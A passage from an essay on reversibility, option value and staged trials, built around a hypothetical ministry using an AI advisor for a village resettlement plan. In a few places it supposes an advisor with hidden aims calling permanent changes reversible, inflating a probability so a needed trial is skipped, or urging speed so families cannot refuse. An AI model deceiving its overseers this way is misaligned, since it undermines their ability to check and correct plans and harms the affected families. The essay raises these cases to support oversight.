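Villagers could also report problems at any time, by telephone or in person, to an auditor outside the ministry. Each adult could report separately, so an elder couldn't speak for everyone. The auditor would inspect a reported fault within a week and publish the result without naming anyone. Some people would exaggerate in the hope of compensation, but the auditor could check claims about a well by measuring it.

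The protection matters because officials will also draw conclusions from silence. Suppose one new well in five is failing. If people feel safe, 60 percent of villages with a failing well report it, and so do 10 percent of villages whose well is fine. A report raises the chance that the well is failing from 20 to 60 percent, and silence lowers it to 10 percent. If people fear punishment, perhaps only 10 percent of villages with a failing well report it, along with 5 percent of the others. Silence then lowers the chance only to 19 percent. Officials would hear fewer complaints and might think the villages were doing well, though they would have learned almost nothing from the silence.

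If the trial met its criteria, the committee could choose the next 100 villages by lot and track maize prices as the number of villages grew. If the plan was good, the delay would harm families still waiting for it, so the ministry would also have to decide how much delay a better answer justified.

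## Reversibility and the value of waiting

The trial would promise families that they could go back within three seasons. The ministry could keep that promise only if the families' houses were still standing, nobody else had taken their fields, and they could still get seed that grows there. *Reversibility* is the degree to which people can restore the earlier state, or one as good, without more loss or hardship than they can bear. An overseer who can't tell whether a plan is good may still be able to tell whether people could recover if it turned out badly.

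### What it takes to go back

In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, Verbruggen (2013) judges reversibility by how long a change lasts, how much it costs to revoke, and whether anything can replace what people lost. Whether something can be replaced depends on what people valued about it. A family that loses a goat will usually accept another goat, but a family whose ancestors' graves end up under a maize field won't accept new graves. Reversibility also depends on who has to undo the change. The ministry could rebuild a house in a month, while a family that sold its oxen to pay for the move might never be able to rebuild.

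*Reversible experiments*, a study of nuclear waste, counts a technology as reversible only if people can stop it from spreading further and undo the harm it has already done. The study concludes that burying highly radioactive waste deep underground isn't reversible, even though planners now pay more attention to retrieving the waste. The farm ministry could easily meet the first condition but not the second. If it stopped after 300 villages, it would spare the remaining families but do nothing for the 150,000 households that had already moved.

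The obstacles to going back can be physical, institutional or political.

| Form | What would have to come back | What could prevent it in the resettlement plan |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Soil, water, buildings, animals, seed | Nobody has grown the old maize for years, and the stored seed has died |
| Institutional | Laws, offices, records, working rules | New land titles have replaced the old shared claims to pasture |
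| Political | The willingness of those in power to turn back | The minister's career depends on the plan, and new owners want to keep the vacated fields |

Governments can often reverse a law easily, especially before anyone has had to obey it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the European Union has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. Sri Lanka's government also lifted its fertiliser ban within seven months, but that did not bring back the lost harvest. An overseer who hears that a plan is reversible should therefore ask whether its effects can be undone or only the law.

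Institutions may also undo a change only in part. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) predicts that after a temporary crisis, governments will only partly roll back the AI systems they use to check compliance with rules, especially where those systems are widely installed. The prediction is theoretical, but it fits the groundnut scheme, which ministers continued for three years after its failure was visible.

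### Small steps that add up

Gradual changes can be hard to reverse, though people often treat them as reversible. Sudden changes can be easy to reverse, as with a new tax form that can simply be withdrawn. Suppose ten of a valley's hundred families leave each year, and a trader keeps visiting only while at least sixty remain. During the first four years, any family that has left can return to a working village. In the fifth year ten more families leave, as before, but the trader stops coming, and all fifty families who have left no longer have a working village to return to.

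Social scientists call this *lock-in*. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) explains that it often results less from a technology being better than from sunk costs, routines, the need to do what others are doing, and small chance events. Reliance on an advisor could develop the same way. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues that institutions can lose control without any single catastrophe, by steadily sending more of their important decisions through whichever system is most efficient.

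Some parliaments have taken modest steps towards using AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation*, Italy's Chamber of Deputies supports a project that summarises amendments, and New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI for first drafts of explanatory notes. Either country could stop tomorrow. But if the farm ministry used its advisor first for planting dates, then for village sites and then for district budgets, it might find after ten years that none of its staff could plan without the advisor.

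Reviewing each step separately won't catch this, because each one looks small compared with the step before. The ministry should compare the current state with the starting point and limit the total change. It might decide, for example, that no valley may fall below sixty families until parliament has agreed to give up the option of reversing the plan.

### Why waiting can be worth something

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied environmental damage in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by considering a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they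 don't mind taking risks.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning for a piece of land that a planner can develop now or later. Development is permanent, and the planner will learn what the land is worth in each use before the second period begins. Let D be the later benefit of developing the land and P the later benefit of preserving it. A planner who must settle the land's future today can only pick the use with the better average. A planner who leaves it undeveloped for now can pick the better use once the facts are known. The *option value* is the difference:

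E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Here E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The difference can't be negative, because a planner who waits can still make the choice they would have made without waiting. But waiting gives up whatever the land would have earned in the meantime, so it isn't always the better choice, even when the option value is positive.

Waiting is useful only if the planner can learn something from it, as OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, distinguishes waiting from piloting. A company that merely waits keeps its money but learns nothing about how the technology would work in its own organisation. A pilot teaches it this, but has value only if the results can change the later decision. A trial would therefore be pointless if the minister had already promised the country that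 the plan would cover all 800 villages.

Estimates of how much option value matters in practice are scarce and vary widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary values correctly. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the value they placed on having another year to learn was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the cleanup. The farm ministry should probably find out about the goats before trying to calculate option value precisely.

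### A worked example

Suppose the resettlement plan has a 0.8 chance of being sound, and that it gains 10 if it is sound and loses 30 if it is not. A trial delays the plan and reduces the gain from 10 to 8. If the trial shows the plan is unsound, the ministry drops it and ends up where it started.

| What the ministry does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the plan | | 0 |
| Launches at once with no way back | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |
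| Runs a perfect trial, then launches if the plan is sound | 0.8 × (10 − 2) | 6.4 |
| Launches at once with a way back that limits the loss to 5 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 | 7 |

OECD measures the gain from waiting against the better immediate choice. If the ministry can't reverse a launch, its better immediate choice is to launch, which is worth 2, so the trial adds 4.4.

No real trial is perfect. Suppose this one never fails a sound plan but catches an unsound one with probability c. The trial is worth 6.4 − 6(1 − c), which is more than 2 if c is above about 0.27. So even a trial that misses almost three-quarters of unsound plans would be better than launching without one, because the loss it sometimes prevents is so large.

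A good way back can be better than a trial. Launching at once beats even the perfect trial if the way back keeps the loss below 8, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.4, the value of the perfect trial. The way back is worth 5 to a ministry that would otherwise launch without one, but only 0.6 to a ministry that could run a perfect trial instead. Keeping the way back open means maintaining hundreds of thousands of empty houses, and if that costs more than 0.6, a ministry that can run the perfect trial should choose the trial.

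The answer also depends on the 0.8 probability that the plan is sound, which may have come from the advisor. If the plan can't be reversed, running the perfect trial first is better unless that probability exceeds about 94 percent. If the advisor claims 97 percent when the true figure is 80, the ministry will skip a trial it needed. Officials should therefore be most careful about accepting a probability when it is the reason for not testing the plan.

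### Ways to keep the way back open

Few published proposals deal with policies that an AI system has written. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, comes closest, but considers an AI system with authority to govern, whereas the ministry's advisor can only recommend. Most other proposals concern the regulation of AI or the control of AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), for example, recommends that governments treat their policies on AI as provisional and plan from the start how to revise them or roll them back. The ministry can borrow some of these ideas, but their supporters haven't tested them on anything like a resettlement.

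A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* recommends such clauses for AI regulation but describes how they can fail. Supporters of a bill may win over opponents by promising an honest review later, but then the politics shift, the review omits something important, and the temporary law becomes permanent. Reviews by themselves may change little. Nine American agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and altered very few, although a later set of reviews led agencies to revise, clarify or remove text 90 percent of the time.

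For the resettlement, the power to move families could expire after the first 100 villages unless parliament reviewed the published results and voted to renew it. The funding for pumps and clinics should not expire with it, or the families who had already moved would be stranded. Frazier also suggests *sunrise clauses*, which keep a law from taking effect until the responsible agency shows that it can enforce the law. The ministry could similarly require that no family move until the pipes carry water and the seed is in the store.

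Keeping the old system running protects things a law can't bring back, such as seed and the skill of growing it. The ministry could preserve both by paying a few farmers in each valley to grow the old maize every year. Sri Lanka's farmers had almost stopped growing traditional rice, so they had little to fall back on when the fertiliser ran out.

The ministry should also set stop conditions in advance. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a procedure for AI agents that modify themselves. Developers freeze the new version, audit it, run it on a limited scale, and make it permanent only if it meets criteria they set beforehand. If the agent changes during the limited run, the result counts as a new version and needs its own approval. The ministry could apply the same rule to its advisor's plans. If the advisor rewrites the seed package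 after forty villages have tried it, the results from those villages apply only to the old package, and the new one would need separate approval.

The same work warns that restoring an agent's old settings doesn't reverse what it has already done in the outside world, so developers need to prepare remedies beforehand. This applies even more to a resettlement, where a working stop condition may still leave half a valley empty. The ministry should build villages in complete batches, each with its own road, water and clinic, so that it can stop after any batch without leaving people in a half-built village.

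Somebody must also have the ability and authority to use the stop condition. Rost argues that the power to override an AI authority must belong to identifiable human institutions and must not require abilities they lack. A rule that stops the plan when the advisor's model shows falling welfare would fail this test, but officials can apply a rule about litres of water by themselves. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how countries keep control over the AI they depend on, adds that an advisory panel isn't enough if its findings never reach the people who control contracts. The resettlement's auditor should therefore be able to block the next payment to the builders.

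A compensation fund would set money aside before anyone moves. Suppose it would cost $2,000 to bring each household home, or $800 million for all 400,000. With a 20 percent chance of failure, the average cost is $160 million. But the villages share the same seed and much of the same weather, so they would probably fail together, and a $160 million fund would bring home only one family in five. A government that refuses to set aside the full amount leaves most of the risk with the families, and even a full fund can't replace a grave or a variety of maize that has died out.

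### When a plan works only as a whole

Economists' *big-push* argument is that some reforms succeed only if everything changes together. A single shoe factory in a poor region may fail because its workers won't spend all their wages on shoes and nobody else has money to buy them. If investors open many different factories at once, the workers in each become customers of the others. A cautious government that opened one factory as a trial would see it close and wrongly conclude that industry couldn't succeed there. The trial would then be worse than no trial, because it would produce misleading evidence against a good plan.

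How far this argument applies to the resettlement depends on how widely its parts rely on one another. The road, seed and clinic have to arrive together, but they can do so in one village. A trial of forty villages has only 20,000 households, too few for a fertiliser factory that needs 200,000 customers, but the ministry could import fertiliser for the trial and sell it at the price the factory would charge. It couldn't imitate a new national market that way, so the argument is strongest where the benefits come from the size of the whole economy.

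Even a trial that sound plans often fail can be worth running when an unsound plan would do great harm. In the worked example, suppose every unsound plan fails the trial, but some sound ones do too. The trial is still better than an irreversible launch unless more than about 69 percent of sound plans fail it. If the loss from an unsound plan were 5 instead of 30, even a trial that made no mistakes would be worse than launching.

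The big-push argument is also an objection to gradual change, not to reversible change. A country that changes which side of the road people drive on has to do it all at once, but it can switch back. If the resettlement had to happen everywhere at once, the ministry would have more reason to keep the old seed and fields, because it would have no unchanged districts left to compare against. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) raises a similar concern about AI assistants that act on their own initiative. Early, decisive action can change a situation so much that it removes the evidence that the action was a mistake.

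### When waiting costs lives

Delay can also do permanent harm. If a child dies from dirty water during a two-year trial, that death is as permanent as one caused by the plan's failure, but the ministry may find it easier to ignore because it didn't cause it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) supports this objection to waiting with the example of nuclear energy, saying that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheaper nuclear power, with fewer regulatory barriers, could have saved.

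Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives a rule for irreversible decisions: commit only when the loss from waiting exceeds the value of the information gained. Suppose a sound resettlement plan would save 2,000 lives a year and an unsound one would cause 50,000 deaths. A two-year trial would delay a sound plan but prevent the deaths from an unsound one. If the plan has an 80 percent chance of being sound, the delay would lose 3,200 lives on average and the trial would save 10,000. If the chance is 95 percent, the delay would lose 3,800 lives and the trial would save only 2,500, so the ministry should launch the plan without a trial.

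This assumes that families must wait for everything. The ministry could drill wells and send nurses where people live now while it tests the move, which would save many of those lives without emptying a valley. The objection is strongest when the urgent benefit can't be separated from the rest of the plan, or when people are too poor to wait. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* supports the second point in theory. It finds that the usual case for caution holds widely but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another, as a hungry family might be.

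Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid overregulating AI for now while they build up the staff, information and legal powers to act quickly later. They argue that this preparation takes years, so governments can't leave it until the need is obvious. The farm ministry could use a trial period in the same way, by surveying soils and training engineers for all 800 villages. If the results were good, it could extend the plan sooner.

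### When a pause creates opponents

Reformers have a political reason to finish quickly. The people who lose from a change usually notice at once, while the benefits may take years. A pause for review gives the losers time to organise before anyone has benefited enough to defend the plan. Some people may even profit from a half-finished reform. A trader who buys subsidised fertiliser in the new villages and sells it at full price elsewhere will want the trial to continue indefinitely. A sound reform can fail for these reasons, and if a sunset clause requires a fresh vote to keep it going, its opponents need only prevent that vote.

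The ministry can partly address this by distinguishing between these opponents. The trader's objection is not evidence of whether the resettlement is good, and the ministry can reduce the problem by setting a firm end to the trial and closing the price gap. A farmer who objects because the new well is salty is providing the information that the trial was meant to produce. If the ministry moved too fast for that farmer to organise, it would weaken the main protection that Scott found against disastrous schemes.

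The case for speed is therefore stronger when the likely opponents are a small group defending a privilege, and when the government has a believable way to compensate anyone else who loses. It is weaker when the opponents are the people the plan is supposed to help. The ministry should be suspicious if its advisor recommends speed mainly because families would refuse once they saw the results in the first villages.

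### When the advisor is wrong about the way back

An overseer who relies on reversibility needs to know which changes people can undo, and may have to ask the advisor. The advisor could be wrong about this for the same reasons it could be wrong about the rest of the plan. For example, an advisor that works from the land register may count a family as restored once they have their house and field back, even though neighbours have ploughed up the pasture where their goats grazed. An advisor with hidden aims could also describe a permanent change as reversible.

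OECD's method maximises expected value and still gives waiting its proper weight, because it includes waiting among the choices. *Metis AI* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that AI systems built to maximise expected value will systematically underrate the value of keeping options open. The mistake is leaving waiting out, which Fisher admits that he and generations of other human analysts have done. The ministry can correct for it by requiring the advisor to compare launching now with a trial, a delay and a launch that can be reversed.

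Some changes are harder to put into such a comparison. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of transformative experience, in which living through a choice changes what a person values. Children who grow up in a new village may not want their grandparents' farm, even if the ministry has kept it in good condition. An advisor can forecast how many will return, but it can't settle whether parents should count it as a loss if their children don't want to. Families would have to judge this for themselves, which is another reason to let them refuse.

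A small error about whether families can return is enough to change the decision. In the worked example, launching at once was best because families could return, which kept the loss to 5. Suppose instead that some families can't return, and that their share of the loss is what it would have been if return had been impossible for everyone. If more than 12 percent of families can't return, the average loss rises above 8 and the perfect trial becomes the better choice.

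The ministry could check the advisor's percentage itself by paying fifty households to move and then return home after one season, and recording what the return cost and what they couldn't get back. A return after one season would be easier than one after five, so the result would be a best case. If even these families had trouble getting home, the ministry should treat the plan as one it can't undo.
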